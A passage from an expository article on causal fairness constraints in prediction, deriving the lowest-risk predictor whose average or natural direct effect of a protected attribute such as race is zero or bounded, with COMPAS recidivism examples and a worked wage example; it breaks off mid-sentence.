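# Training predictors under limits on the causal effect of a protected attribute

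## Predictors, risk and the causal effects of a protected attribute

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions about people differ between groups, and what to do when those differences are unjust. Some of this work uses causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened if something had been different. Researchers train a predictor to minimize error while keeping the causal effect of a protected attribute, such as race or sex, on its predictions at zero or within a chosen bound.

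Predicting reoffending is a common test case. Courts across the US use Northpointe's risk assessment tool, COMPAS, to help decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for over 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, along with their age, sex, race, prior convictions and whether they reoffended within two years. Nabi and Shpitser trained their own predictors of reoffending on these records in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017), and the data set has since become a standard benchmark.

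A is race, coded 1 for African-American and 0 for Caucasian defendants (the analyses described here leave out everyone else), W is age and sex, M is prior convictions, and Y is 1 if the person reoffends within two years and 0 if not. Race affects a defendant's score if the score would have been different had the defendant's race been different. A gap in average scores between the groups is not enough to show this, since the groups may simply differ in age. The effect can be direct, if the predictor takes race as an input and gives it some weight, or it can go through prior convictions, if race influences who gets convicted and convictions raise the score. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the direct effect at 0.044 in the COMPAS data. This means that a switch from Caucasian to African-American,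 with convictions left as they would be for a Caucasian defendant, raises the estimated probability of reoffending by 4.4 percentage points on average.

### Loss, risk and the unconstrained predictor

A predictor f is a function that turns a person's inputs, Z, into a number. A loss is the penalty for one prediction, such as the squared error (Y − f(Z))². For an outcome Y that is either 0 or 1, the common alternative is cross-entropy, −Y log f(Z) − (1 − Y) log(1 − f(Z)). If f predicts a 0.9 probability that someone will reoffend, the squared error is 0.01 and the cross-entropy about 0.11 if they do, and 0.81 and about 2.30 if they don't. The risk of f is its expected loss, E[loss], over the whole population, not just the people in the training data.

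With no limit on the causal effect of the protected attribute, the predictor with the lowest risk is the conditional mean, f0(z) = E[Y | Z = z]. A predictor gives everyone with inputs z the same prediction, c, so under squared error their average loss is the variance of Y among them plus (f0(z) − c)². The variance does not depend on c, and the second term is zero when c = f0(z). Averaging over everyone shows that the excess risk of any other predictor f over f0 is E[(f(Z) − f0(Z))²]. Under cross-entropy, the average loss among people with inputs z is −f0(z) log c − (1 − f0(z)) log(1 − c), and setting the derivative in c to zero again gives c = f0(z).

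Nabi and colleagues put no restriction on the shape of f, so f0 is the best of all functions of Z, including nonlinear ones. It reproduces every regularity in the data that helps prediction, including any that runs from race to the outcome.

### Causal graphs and potential outcomes

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. In the recidivism example, arrows run from A to M, from M to Y, from A directly to Y, and from W to both M and Y. Each variable has a structural equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random error. To find what would have happened under a different race, the analyst replaces the equation for A with a fixed value a, keeps the other equations and the errors unchanged, and recomputes Y. The result is the potential outcome Y(a). Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) and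 Y(1), only one of which occurs.

In such a graph, a confounder is a common cause of A and Y, and it produces an association between them that is not an effect of A. A mediator is a variable that A influences and that in turn influences Y, so the association it carries is part of A's effect. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) draw a graph for a recidivism score in which birthplace is a confounder, tied to race by historical segregation, and prior criminal records are a mediator. Throughout, W stands for covariates that A does not cause, including confounders.

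Ignoring a confounder can completely hide a large effect. Nabi and Shpitser give a hypothetical hiring case in which the protected attribute is a past conviction, which some US states forbid employers to hold against applicants. Gender is the confounder. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one; for women the rates are 1% and 5%. Within each gender, the employer therefore strongly prefers applicants without a conviction. But the raw hiring rates are almost equal, at 5.95% with a conviction and 5.15% without, so a check of those rates alone would suggest that convictions do no harm. If convictions were assigned at random, the hiring rates would be 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

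### The average treatment effect and the natural direct effect

The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the average change in the outcome when A switches from 0 to 1 and everything that A causes changes with it:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The direct effect of A is measured with the mediators held fixed. Fixing them at the same level for everybody gives a "controlled" direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, argues for holding each person's mediators at the value they would naturally have had under A = 0, which gives the "natural" direct effect. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has a controlled direct effect when the aspirin is fixed at a positive dose, but its natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug.

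In symbols, M(0) is the value the mediators would take under A = 0, and Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome if A were 1 while the mediators stayed at M(0). The natural direct effect, or NDE, is then

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)].

Robins and Greenland had defined the same quantity in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and Pearl renamed it the "natural" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The indirect effect is the rest of the total effect, ATE − NDE = E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))].

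The following example illustrates the split with invented numbers, leaving out W and assuming no confounding. In it, 30% of Caucasian and 50% of African-American defendants have a prior conviction. The true probability of reoffending for Caucasian defendants is 0.20 without a conviction and 0.50 with one. For African-American defendants, it is 0.25 and 0.60. The direct difference is therefore 0.05 among people without convictions and 0.10 among people with them. The NDE averages these differences using the conviction rates under A = 0, which gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065. The overall probability of reoffending is 0.425 for African-American defendants and 0.29 for Caucasian defendants, so the ATE is 0.135 and the indirect effect is the remaining 0.07.

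Pearl defines the indirect effect slightly differently, as the change when the mediators shift but A stays at 0. In this example it is 0.06. This indirect effect and the NDE do not sum to the total effect, because a conviction raises the probability by more in one group than in the other. Defining the indirect effect by subtraction, as Nabi and Shpitser also do, ensures that the two sum to the total.

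### From definitions to data

No data set contains potential outcomes, so an analyst needs assumptions to compute the effects from records of A, W, M and Y. Computing the ATE requires three assumptions.

Consistency means that the outcome observed for a person with A = a is that person's Y(a). No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same W, Y(a) is independent of A. Overlap means that both values of A occur with non-negligible probability at every value of W, so that people with the same covariates but different values of A can be compared. Formally, neither π(0|w) nor π(1|w) may be close to zero, where the propensity π(a|w) is the probability that A = a among people with covariates w.

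Given these, E[Y(a)] is the average over W of E[Y(a) | W]. No unmeasured confounding allows the analyst to restrict this inner mean to people with A = a, and consistency then turns Y(a) into the observed Y. What is left is E[f0(a, W)], where f0 is the conditional mean of Y given A and W. So the ATE equals E[f0(1, W) − f0(0, W)]. The same expression makes sense for any predictor f that uses only A and W:

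θ(f) = E[f(1, W) − f(0, W)].

This is the constraint value of f. Both terms average over W in the whole population, so an age difference between the groups does not affect this value, although it would affect a plain comparison of group averages.

Identifying the NDE requires more assumptions. A must be unconfounded with the mediators M given W, and A and M together must be unconfounded with Y. Overlap must also extend to the mediators: any value of M that occurs under A = 0 must also occur under A = 1 among people with the same W. Fourth, given W, the outcome a person would have with A = 1 and the mediators at m must be independent of the mediator value the same person would have with A = 0. This "cross-world" assumption is specific to effects of this type and links two situations that no one is ever in at once. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that measuring a natural direct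 effect by experiment would require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Structural equations with mutually independent errors guarantee the cross-world condition, but whether such errors are plausible is disputed.

With γ(m|a,w) for the probability that M = m among people with A = a and covariates w, these assumptions turn the mean of Y(1, M(0)) into the average over W of Σₘ f0(1, m, W) γ(m|0, W). Subtracting the corresponding term for A = 0 gives the NDE, and for a general predictor that uses A, M and W the constraint value is

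θ(f) = E[ Σₘ {f(1, m, W) − f(0, m, W)} γ(m|0, W) ].

The formula takes the difference that A alone makes at each value of the mediators and weights it by how often that value occurs under A = 0. In the invented example, weights from the African-American group would have given 0.075 instead of 0.065.

### Effects on the outcome and effects on the prediction

Both formulas give the effect of A on Y when evaluated at f0, and the effect of A on the output of f when evaluated at another predictor f. The limit applies to the second effect, so holding θ(f) at zero changes the predictions but not the actual causes of reoffending.

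When f is the true conditional mean, the two readings coincide. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a finer version of this for graphs of the shape described above: the direct, indirect and confounded parts of the disparity are each the same for the score that minimizes expected squared error as for the outcome. So a well-estimated unconstrained predictor reproduces the existing effect at full size. The equality no longer holds once someone turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. In their example, a company that has hired 49% of female and 51% of male applicants fits the best score and then hires everyone who scores at least one half, which means it hires every man and no woman.

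*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses lending to show why someone might want a protected attribute to affect the prediction less than it affects the outcome. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of some group, who then default on loans more often because they are out of work. An accurate predictor will forecast these defaults, but a lender who acts on the forecast penalises people for a disadvantage outside their control.

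The two readings also require different assumptions. The total effect on the prediction requires only that A does not cause W, because anyone who has f can compute f(1, w) and f(0, w). The direct effect on the prediction requires γ(m|0, w) to be the distribution the mediators would have under A = 0, which in turn requires consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding between A and M. Unmeasured causes of Y and the cross-world assumption matter only when θ(f0) is interpreted as an effect on the outcome.

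### Which effect to limit

A user who considers any influence of the attribute unacceptable should limit the ATE, while one who considers some routes legitimate should limit a direct effect. Nabi and Benkeser (2024) describe the choice in roughly these terms in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*. The classic case for the direct effect comes from employment law. Pearl cites a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, under which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". "Everything else" includes qualifications, even where sex or race has influenced them. Plecko and Bareinboim connect this kind of allowance to the legal idea of business necessity, under which a decision-maker may use a relevant characteristic even though its use produces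 a disparity.

Whether a mediator is legitimate depends on the setting and cannot be determined from the data. In their COMPAS analysis, Nabi and Shpitser assume, for illustration, that prior convictions are a fair basis for prediction. However, Rho and colleagues note that racial bias may make a judge stricter about the same conduct, and Kusner and colleagues describe neighbourhoods where arrests are high because there are many police, not because residents break the law more often. Anyone who believes convictions reflect such bias or policing has reason to limit the total effect. But a predictor under the ATE limit, as set out above, does not use M at all, so it loses the information M carries.

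Both limits rest on an idea from Nabi and Shpitser, who define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along causal paths that the user has declared impermissible. Their definition generalises Pearl's account of the hiring case. They argue from intuitions about examples, which they call the gold standard for judging a definition of fairness. For example, a construction firm might give applicants a strength test. Gender should not influence hiring directly or through the number of children an applicant has, but it may do so through the test, because the job demands strength. For an accounting job, the path through the same test would be impermissible. Limits on the NDE and the ATE are two cases of this scheme, the first treating only the direct arrow from A to Y as impermissible and the second treating every path from A to Y as impermissible. Nabi and Shpitser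 also allowed for a tolerance by setting upper and lower bounds on the impermissible effect, and they trained their predictors by maximum likelihood within those bounds. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still defines a fair predictor by a set of allowed and a set of not-allowed paths.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in the same year, is stricter because it applies to each individual. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for an individual with given attributes, the distribution of the prediction would be the same had that individual's protected attribute been different. For a predictor of the form f(A, W), this means f(1, w) = f(0, w) at every w, whereas θ(f) = 0 requires only that the differences cancel on average. Kusner and colleagues object to average criteria because the average effect could be zero even if half the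 population suffered strong discrimination and the other half enjoyed strong favour. The simplest way to meet their standard is to use only inputs that A does not cause, but there may be few of these. Other methods require a model of each person's unobserved background, and so stronger assumptions. The guarantees in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026), for example, assume that the background factors can be recovered exactly from a person's features and protected attribute. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) combines the two approaches by defining a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the attribute differed along the unfair paths only.

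## How the best predictor under a causal limit is derived

A limit on the ATE and a limit on the NDE lead to the same mathematical problem: among all predictors with θ(f) = 0, find the one with the lowest risk. The problem is tractable because both constraint values are weighted averages of the predictions,

θ(f) = E[k(Z) f(Z)].

For the ATE, the constraint weight k(Z) is 1/π(1|W) for people with A = 1 and −1/π(0|W) for people with A = 0. Dividing by the propensity gives each group the covariate distribution of the whole population, so the weighted average of the predictions equals E[f(1, W) − f(0, W)]. For the NDE, the weight has a further factor that gives the mediators their distribution under A = 0. The derivation under squared error needs only that E[k²] is nonzero and finite. E[k²] is infinite only when overlap is poor.

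### Squared error: the closest point on a plane

Under squared error, the excess risk of f is E[(f − f0)²]. In a space whose points are predictors and whose dot product is E[fg], this is the squared distance from f to f0. The condition E[kf] = 0 means that f is at right angles to k, so the predictors that meet the limit form a plane through the origin, and f* is the point on that plane closest to f0. The shortest route from a point to a plane is perpendicular to the plane, which here is the direction of k. So f* = f0 − ck for some number c. The limit requires θ(f0) − cE[k²] = 0, which fixes c and gives

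f* = f0 − θ(f0) k / E[k²].

A short calculation confirms that nothing else does better. Take any f with θ(f) = 0 and split its distance from f0 into (f − f*) + (f* − f0). When the sum is squared, the cross term is −2cE[k(f − f*)] = −2c(θ(f) − θ(f*)), which is zero because both predictors meet the limit. Therefore

E[(f − f0)²] = E[(f − f*)²] + θ(f0)² / E[k²].

The last term is the excess risk of f*, which no predictor that meets the limit can avoid. The term before it is the additional risk of any other predictor that meets the limit. Nabi and Benkeser prove the formula for f* and its distance from f0 for a broader class of effects, with only k changing from one effect to another. In this class, the user may forbid any set of causal paths whose joint effect can be identified from the data.

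The correction has three parts, which Nabi and Benkeser interpret separately. One is θ(f0), the size of the effect to be removed. The excess risk grows with the square of θ(f0), so removing an effect twice as large adds four times as much excess risk.

Each prediction moves in proportion to its own weight k, so the predictions with the most influence on the constraint value change the most. If θ(f0) is positive, predictions fall for people with A = 1 and rise for people with A = 0, and they move furthest for people whose value of A is rare given their covariates.

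E[k²] measures the spread of the weights. When some weights are much larger than others, a few large changes to the predictions account for most of the required reduction in the causal effect, and the average squared change is small. When all the weights are about the same size, every prediction has to move by about the same amount, and the average squared change is larger.

The correction doesn't change the average prediction. A has no effect on a predictor that outputs 1 for everyone, so that predictor's constraint value, E[k · 1], must be zero. The correction is a multiple of k, so it also averages to zero, and E[f*] = E[f0] = E[Y]. Nabi and Benkeser point out that the best correction must have a mean of zero. Subtracting a non-zero mean from a correction would reduce the squared error without changing the constraint value.

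However, the average prediction within each group changes. For both effects, the mean of k among people with A = 1 is 1/P(A = 1), so their average prediction falls by θ(f0) / (P(A = 1) E[k²]) when θ(f0) is positive. The average for people with A = 0 rises by the same expression with P(A = 0) in place of P(A = 1). The unconstrained predictor's average matches the true rate in each group. In the recidivism example, the constrained predictor would therefore predict too little reoffending on average for African-American defendants and too much for Caucasian defendants, and the two errors would cancel over the whole population.

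When Y is 0 or 1, the formula can also give predictions below 0 or above 1. If f0 is 0.03 for some defendant and the correction subtracts 0.05, the predicted probability of reoffending is −0.02. Cross-entropy loss rules out such predictions, but it does not measure risk as a distance, so the geometric argument no longer applies.

### Gradients and the path of solutions

Nabi and colleagues presented a more general method in an April 2024 paper, which they revised and retitled in July 2025. The method applies to other losses and to constraints that are not weighted averages of the predictions.

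The method starts from small changes to a predictor f. A path through f is a family of predictors, one for each value of a number δ, that equals f at δ = 0. Its direction, h(z), is the rate at which the prediction for inputs z changes with δ at δ = 0. The simplest path is f + δh. When f predicts a probability, Nabi and colleagues instead add δh to the log-odds of f, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The rate of change is then f(1 − f)h, but the factor f(1 − f) appears in both the risk and the constraint, so it cancels.

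Moving along a path changes both the risk and the constraint value. The first assumption, A1, is that each changes at a rate that is linear in h and no larger than a fixed multiple of √E[h²]. By the Riesz representation theorem, each then has a gradient, a function D for which the rate equals E[D(Z) h(Z)]. D(z) measures how strongly the quantity responds to a small change in the prediction at z. Under squared error, the gradient of the risk is D_R = 2(f − f0), which is zero at f0. The gradient of the constraint, D_Θ, is k for both the ATE and the NDE, whatever f is. For these effects, the constraint satisfies A1 exactly when E[k²] is finite.

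The second assumption, A2, is that D_Θ is not zero at f*. This can fail if the limit θ(f) = 0 is written as θ(f)² = 0. The same predictors satisfy both, but the gradient of the squared version is 2θ(f)k, which is zero at all of them and so gives the method no direction to move in. Nabi and colleagues note that A2 is sufficient but not necessary. It requires the gradient to be non-zero at practically every z, whereas the geometric argument needs only that k is not zero everywhere.

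Suppose now that f meets the limit and that D_R is not a multiple of D_Θ. Then some direction h leaves the constraint value unchanged to first order while reducing the risk, so f cannot be the best predictor. At the optimum, therefore, the two gradients must be proportional:

D_R(f) + λ D_Θ(f) = 0 at every z.

For each value of the multiplier λ, the predictor f_λ minimizes R(f) + λθ(f), where R is the risk. As λ varies, these predictors form a path that Nabi and colleagues call the constraint-specific path. It passes through f0 at λ = 0 and reaches f* at the value of λ for which θ(f_λ) = 0.

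Under squared error, the condition is 2(f − f0) + λk = 0, so f_λ = f0 − λk/2 and the path is a straight line. The constraint value along this path is θ(f0) − λE[k²]/2, which reaches zero at λ = 2θ(f0)/E[k²]. Substituting this λ into f_λ gives the same f* as before.

For some combinations of loss and constraint, nobody can solve the condition for f directly. Nabi and colleagues then differentiate it with respect to λ, which gives the slope of the path:

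df_λ/dλ = −D_Θ / (∂D_R/∂f + λ ∂D_Θ/∂f).

An analyst starts at f0, computes the slope for every z, takes a small step, and recomputes the slope at the new predictor. The analyst also records the constraint value at each step to find where it comes closest to zero. Under squared error and a causal limit, the slope is always −k/2, so the steps follow the straight line exactly. This scheme is unnecessary for the ATE or the NDE because both losses have closed forms for f_λ.

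A derivative of zero can mark a maximum as well as a minimum, so Nabi and colleagues also check second derivatives. When the constraint is linear in f, a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or cross-entropy, is enough to ensure a minimum.

The derivation can fail when the constraint is not linear in f. Nabi and colleagues also treat a limit that requires the mean squared error to be the same in both groups. Within each group, the gradient of that constraint is a multiple of the gradient of the risk, so f0 solves the condition for every λ even when it violates the limit. The valid solutions keep f0 for the group whose outcomes are harder to predict and worsen the predictions for the other group until the average errors match. There are generally infinitely many ways to do this, all with the same risk. Limits on the ATE and NDE avoid the problem because they are linear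 in f, so k does not depend on f.

### Why the multiplier is a maximum

Lemma 1 in the April 2024 version of the paper describes f* and its multiplier as the pair that jointly minimizes R(f) + λθ(f). No such pair exists if the lemma is read literally, because for any f with θ(f) ≠ 0, a λ with the opposite sign to θ(f) and a large enough magnitude makes the sum arbitrarily low.

The squared-error case shows what happens instead. Minimizing over f first gives f_λ = f0 − λk/2. Its excess risk is λ²E[k²]/4, and the penalty λθ(f_λ) is λθ(f0) − λ²E[k²]/2. Together they come to

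R(f0) + λθ(f0) − λ²E[k²]/4.

This is a downward-opening parabola in λ, so it has no minimum. Its maximum is at λ = 2θ(f0)/E[k²], the correct multiplier, and exceeds R(f0) by θ(f0)²/E[k²], the excess risk of f*. The multiplier therefore maximizes the expression that it is supposed to minimize according to the lemma. The lemma's conclusion still holds because its proof uses only the fact that the derivative in λ is zero, which is true at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

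The same holds for other losses. For a fixed f, R(f) + λθ(f) is a straight line in λ, and the minimum of such lines at each λ is always a concave function of λ. The value of this function at any λ is also a lower bound on the risk of every permitted predictor, because if f meets the limit, then R(f) = R(f) + λθ(f), which is at least R(f_λ) + λθ(f_λ). If f_λ itself meets the limit, its risk equals the bound, so no permitted predictor has lower risk. This proves that f_λ = f* at the right λ without using A2 or derivatives.

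In optimization, this lower bound is called the Lagrangian dual, and the difference between the highest bound and the lowest permitted risk is the duality gap. For the ATE and NDE limits, the gap is zero if f may be any function and the expectations are known exactly. In practice, the model has finitely many parameters and the expectations are estimated from a sample. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) bounds the combined error from these two approximations and concludes that constrained learning problems are essentially no harder than unconstrained ones.

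### Cross-entropy

Because θ is a weighted average, the problem of minimizing R(f) + λθ(f) splits into a separate problem for each z. Under cross-entropy, the task is to find the prediction f between 0 and 1 that minimizes

−f0 log f − (1 − f0) log(1 − f) + λkf.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (f − f0) / (f(1 − f)) + λk = 0. Multiplying through by f(1 − f) and collecting terms produces a quadratic equation:

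λk f² − (1 + λk) f + f0 = 0.

If f0 is strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one root of the quadratic is a probability. At f = 0, the left side equals f0, which is positive. At f = 1, it equals f0 − 1, which is negative. The curve therefore crosses zero between 0 and 1. It cannot cross twice there, because a second crossing would make it positive at f = 1.

Which root this is depends on the direction in which the parabola opens. If λk is positive, it opens upwards and is still below zero at f = 1, so the larger root is above 1 and the smaller one is the probability. If λk is negative, it opens downwards and is above zero at f = 0, so the smaller root is negative and the larger one is the probability. The same expression covers both cases, because dividing by a negative 2λk reverses the order of the roots:

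f_λ = (1 + λk − √((1 + λk)² − 4λk f0)) / (2λk).

This holds for both groups, but Nabi and Benkeser print the formula in Lemma 6 with an extra factor of 2A − 1 in front of the square root. The factor has no effect when A = 1, but when A = 0 it changes the minus sign to a plus and selects the wrong root. For a person with A = 0, f0 = 0.3 and λk = −0.5, the correct prediction is about 0.42, while the printed formula gives −1.42.

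The factor does belong in the version that Nabi and colleagues use, which has λ + 1/k where the formula above has 1 + λk, and 2λ in the denominator. Getting from one to the other means multiplying top and bottom by k. Since k is negative when A = 0, this step absorbs the sign factor, but Nabi and Benkeser's proof carries it over. An equivalent form avoids both the choice of sign and the division by zero at λ = 0:

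f_λ = 2f0 / (1 + λk + √((1 + λk)² − 4λk f0)).

The last step is to find λ, which has no general closed form. Both papers propose a grid search, in which the analyst tries many values and keeps the one that brings the constraint value closest to zero. Differentiating the condition shows that f_λ changes with λ at the rate −k / (f0/f_λ² + (1 − f0)/(1 − f_λ)²), so the constraint value always falls as λ rises. For very large λ, the predictions approach 0 for everyone with A = 1 and 1 for everyone with A = 0, and the constraint value approaches −1. For very negative λ, it approaches 1. The constraint value is therefore zero at exactly one λ, which the analyst can also find by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

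Nabi and Benkeser rewrite the solution in a form that resembles the one for squared error:

f* = f0 − θ(f0) k v / E[k²v], where v = f*(1 − f*).

This equation shows how the correction differs, although it is no use for computing f* because f* appears on both sides. The factor v is largest when the prediction is one half and shrinks towards zero as the prediction approaches 0 or 1. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so predictions near 0 or 1 move less than their weight k alone would suggest, and none leaves the permitted range.

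Nabi and Benkeser use the same form to show that the mean squared difference between f* and f0 is at most θ(f0)² / (4E[k²v]). It is also at least θ(f0)² / E[k²], because no predictor that meets the limit is closer to f0 than the squared-error solution. Because v is at most one quarter, the two bounds are close when the constrained predictions are near one half and can be far apart when the outcome is rare. The excess risk is now E[f0 log(f0/f*) + (1 − f0) log((1 − f0)/(1 − f*))], the average penalty for using f* when the true probability is f0, rather than the mean squared difference.

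With cross-entropy, the correction is also no longer guaranteed to leave the average prediction unchanged. The correction is now λkv, which need not average to zero even though k does. Since f* meets the limit, the average prediction changes by λE[k f*²], which is zero only if A also has no average effect on the square of the prediction. An analyst who needs the average predicted probability to match the overall rate of reoffending should check it after applying the correction.

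Nabi and Benkeser found that the solution regains its simple form when the limit applies to the average effect of A on the log-odds of the prediction, log(f/(1 − f)). The penalized loss at z is then the cross-entropy for a person whose true probability is f0 − λk, so the minimizer is f_λ = f0 − λk, provided that this is between 0 and 1. The correction is again a multiple of k and again averages to zero, although we must still search for λ, now over a restricted range. However, differences that average to zero in log-odds need not average to zero in probability, so a predictor that meets the log-odds limit will generally have a non-zero ATE or NDE on the probability scale.

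### A bound instead of zero

A user may accept a small effect and require only |θ(f)| ≤ t. Under squared error, the closest predictor to f0 with θ(f) = s is f0 − (θ(f0) − s)k/E[k²], and its excess risk is (θ(f0) − s)²/E[k²]. The best s is therefore the value in [−t, t] nearest to θ(f0).

If θ(f0) is already within the bound, that value is θ(f0) itself, and the best predictor is f0, unchanged. Otherwise it is t or −t, whichever has the same sign as θ(f0). The predictor moves just far enough to reach the bound, and the excess risk is

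(|θ(f0)| − t)² / E[k²].

Nabi and colleagues derive the same rule from complementary slackness, a general principle for inequality constraints. They write each inequality as Ω(f) ≤ 0, here θ(f) − t ≤ 0 and −θ(f) − t ≤ 0, and give it a multiplier μ that cannot be negative. At the optimum, μΩ(f) = 0, so μ can be positive only if the inequality holds with equality. In practice, the analyst checks f0 first and stops if it satisfies both inequalities. If it doesn't, the analyst moves along the path of solutions until the constraint value reaches the bound. This also works for cross-entropy, where the constraint value falls steadily as λ rises.

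Under squared error, excess risk grows with the square of the reduction in the effect, so halving the effect produces a quarter of the excess risk of removing it. For example, Nabi and colleagues estimated a direct effect of 0.044 in the COMPAS data. A bound of 0.05 would not change the predictor, a bound of 0.022 would produce a quarter of the full excess risk, and tightening the bound from 0.022 to zero would add the other three quarters.

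The absolute value of the multiplier λ is the rate at which the risk rises as the bound t tightens. For t smaller than |θ(f0)|, this rate is 2(|θ(f0)| − t)/E[k²] per unit of effect removed. It is highest at t = 0, so removing the last of the effect raises the risk fastest.

### Several limits at once

A user might want to limit the effects of race and of sex together, or the effect of race among men and among women separately. Each limit j has its own constraint value, θ_j(f) = E[k_j f], and its own weight. Under squared error, the predictors that meet all the limits form the intersection of several planes, and the shortest route to it from f0 is a combination of the weights:

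f* = f0 − Σ_j c_j k_j.

Requiring θ_i(f*) = 0 for every limit i gives one linear equation per limit, Σ_j E[k_i k_j] c_j = θ_i(f0). Solving these equations gives the c_j, and the excess risk is Σ_j c_j θ_j(f0). The solution is unique if no weight is a linear combination of the others. The general form of Nabi and colleagues' assumption A2 is a condition of this kind. When the condition fails, one of the limits follows from the rest and the analyst can drop it.

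The equations separate if E[k_i k_j] = 0 for every pair of limits. This happens with limits on separate subgroups, such as men and women, because each subgroup's weight is zero for everyone outside it. Each subgroup's correction can then be calculated separately, and the increases in prediction error add up. The total increase is never less than under a single limit on the overall average effect, where a positive effect in one subgroup can offset a negative effect in the other.

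Under cross-entropy, Σ_j λ_j k_j replaces λk in the quadratic, and the same root gives the probability. This sum may now be positive or negative in either group, but the proof above holds for either sign. The analyst has to search over all the multipliers at once, and a grid quickly grows large, since 100 values for each of three multipliers makes a million combinations. The dual function is still concave, so standard methods for maximizing concave functions can replace the grid.

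With several inequalities, the analyst must also find which ones bind. Nabi and colleagues first set all the inequality multipliers to zero, solve for any equality constraints and check whether the inequalities hold. If some fail, they let one multiplier at a time become positive and check again, then try larger combinations until every limit holds. With m inequalities there are up to 2^m combinations, so the procedure suits a few limits better than many.

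## Limiting the natural direct effect

The closed forms for f* apply to the natural direct effect once its weight k is known. The constraint value to start from is

θ(f) = E[ Σₘ {f(1, m, W) − f(0, m, W)} γ(m|0, W) ].

Among people with covariates w, a share π(1|w)γ(m|1, w) have A = 1 and M = m. The formula counts their prediction, f(1, m, w), with weight γ(m|0, w) instead. To turn θ(f) into an average over the people who actually occur, we therefore have to multiply each of these predictions by γ(m|0, w) / (π(1|w)γ(m|1, w)). For people with A = 0 the share is π(0|w)γ(m|0, w), so the mediator terms cancel and −1/π(0|w) is left. One expression covers both groups:

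k = (2A − 1)/π(A|W) × γ(M|0, W)/γ(M|A, W).

The first factor is the weight for the ATE. Nabi and colleagues derive the whole expression for a single binary mediator and note that it extends to several mediators and to continuous ones.

The ratio equals 1 for everyone with A = 0, so predictions for people in that group with the same covariates all shift by the same amount, whatever their mediators. In the group with A = 1, the ratio is above 1 for people whose mediator values are more typical of A = 0, and their predictions shift the most. The NDE is the change that people with A = 0 would see if they kept their own mediators and only A switched. Under f, that change depends on what f predicts for people with A = 1 and similar mediators, who may be scarce.

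Nabi and Benkeser illustrate this with a binary mediator and a constant propensity of one half. M equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(2x + 1.5A)), where x is a single covariate, so M = 1 is more common when A = 1 at every x. The weight is −2 for everyone with A = 0. For people with A = 1 and M = 0, the ratio is 1.06 at x = −2, 2.74 at x = 0 and 4.42 at x = 2, so the largest corrections go to people with A = 1, M = 0 and a high x. For people with A = 1, the correction depends on how much more common their value of M is under A = 0, so it can be large even when that value is rare in both groups. At x = 2, for example, the probability that M = 0 is 1.8% when A = 0 and 0.4% when A = 1.

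At the end of that discussion, Nabi and Benkeser mistakenly invert the ratio, which would change the predictions for the wrong people. Anyone implementing the method can catch the error by checking that k averages to zero.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose the unconstrained predictor of hourly wages in dollars is f0 = 10 + 2A + 4M, where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and M is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else. Half the population are men, 20% of women and 60% of men have a degree, and there are no covariates. Its prediction is 2 dollars higher for a man than for a woman with the same education, so the NDE is 2.

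For men without a degree, the weight is 2 × 0.8/0.4 = 4. For men with one, it is 2 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.67.

| Group | Share of population | k | f0 | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, no degree | 0.4 | −2 | 10 | 10.75 |
| Women, degree | 0.1 | −2 | 14 | 14.75 |
| Men, no degree | 0.2 | 4 | 12 | 10.50 |
| Men, degree | 0.3 | 0.67 | 16 | 15.75 |

The mean square of the weights is E[k²] = 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 5.33. Each prediction therefore falls by 2/5.33 = 0.375 times its weight, and the excess risk is 2²/5.33 = 0.75. Predictions fall by 1.50 for men without a degree and by 0.25 for men with a degree, and rise by 0.75 for all women.

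Men without a degree now get 0.25 less than comparable women, and men with a degree get 1.00 more. Weighted by the shares of women without and with a degree, these differences average to 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0, so the predictor meets the limit.

### The rise in the indirect effect

The indirect effect is larger under f* than under f0. Under f0, a degree adds 4 dollars to a man's predicted wage, and the degree rate is 40 points higher among men, so the indirect effect is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 dollars. Under f*, a degree adds 15.75 − 10.50 = 5.25 dollars for men, because predicted wages fell more for men without a degree than for men with one. This raises the indirect effect to 5.25 × 0.4 = 2.1 dollars. Removing the direct effect of 2 dollars therefore lowers the total effect of sex on the prediction by only 1.5 dollars, from 3.6 to 2.1.

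Limiting the natural direct effect does not prevent the indirect effect from changing. The constraint is a single equation in four unknown predictions, so many predictors satisfy it. Among these, minimising squared error selects the one closest to f0, which changes the predictions with large weights in the constraint the most. The indirect effect is a different weighted average of the same predictions, so these changes can change it too.

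It moves in a predictable direction. For each w, define

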